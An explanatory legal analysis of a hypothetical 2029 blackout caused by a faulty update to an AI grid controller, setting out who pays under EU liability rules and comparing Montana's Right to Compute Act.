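Suppose a utility designated as a critical entity buys a newly released AI controller in 2028 for €2 million a year. The contract limits the vendor's total liability to one year's fees and excludes lost revenue. Such caps are common in software contracts, because a vendor earning €2 million a year could not stay in business if it had to pay for a regional blackout.

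In March 2029 the vendor installs an update remotely. A week later, relays clear a routine fault, but the controller needlessly disconnects 80,000 customers for six hours. Engineers find that the update caused the mistake.

Under the AI Act, the utility must report the incident to the vendor and the regulator, stop using the controller while it presents a risk, and keep the logs. The vendor must investigate and correct the controller. A regulator could fine the vendor for inadequate testing, or the utility for having nobody trained to oversee the controller. If both companies met their duties, neither pays a fine, regardless of the size of the blackout.

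Compensation depends on who suffered the loss:

| Loss | Amount | Who must compensate it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled food in 20,000 homes, at €50 each | €1.0m | Vendor |
| A resident's fall on dark stairs | €0.1m | Vendor |
| Spoiled stock in company-owned shops | €1.0m | Nobody, unless national law makes someone liable |
| A factory's lost production | €3.0m | Nobody, unless national law makes someone liable |
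| The utility's repairs and emergency crews | €3.0m | Vendor, up to €2.0m |
| **Total** | **€8.1m** | **Vendor, up to €3.1m** |

If the courts accept that the defect caused the food losses and the fall, the vendor owes those residents €1.1 million. It cannot use the cap against them, because the directive forbids contractual limits on what an injured person can recover. The cap does limit what the utility can recover. The utility must prove a breach of contract, and even if it succeeds, it bears at least €1 million of its own costs. It may be able to pass some of that on to customers through its network charges.

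The shops and the factory bear the remaining €4 million. They could sue the utility or the vendor for negligence, but many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial losses, and some limit what a network operator owes. In Germany, for example, a local network operator owes a low-voltage customer at most €5,000 for property damage caused by ordinary negligence. For a factory, insurance is more realistic protection than a lawsuit.

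Few households would go to court over €50. But the directive lets someone else sue on behalf of many claimants, and it drops an old rule that excluded the first €500 of property damage. If nobody organises such a case, the vendor may in practice pay only for the fall.

If the utility caused the error by retraining the controller in a way the vendor had not allowed, the utility would owe the residents the €1.1 million as a manufacturer. It would also probably have no claim against the vendor for its own €3 million.

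A utility could negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability for errors introduced by its updates, and pay more for the controller in return. This would give the vendor a stronger reason to test each update, but it would not help the factory, which is not a party to the contract.

### The same outage in Montana

Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, addresses critical infrastructure controlled by AI, but its main purpose is to limit the state's power to restrict computing. The bill as introduced would have required companies to be able to shut off the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan every year.

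Legislators removed those requirements. Under the final text, a company that uses a critical AI system to control such infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough, so a utility may be able to rely on one it already has. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill later in 2025.

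After the six-hour outage, a Montana utility would have to show that it had such a policy, but the Act places no matching duty on the vendor. It also gives residents no right to compensation, so they would have to rely on the utility's tariff and ordinary state law. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.
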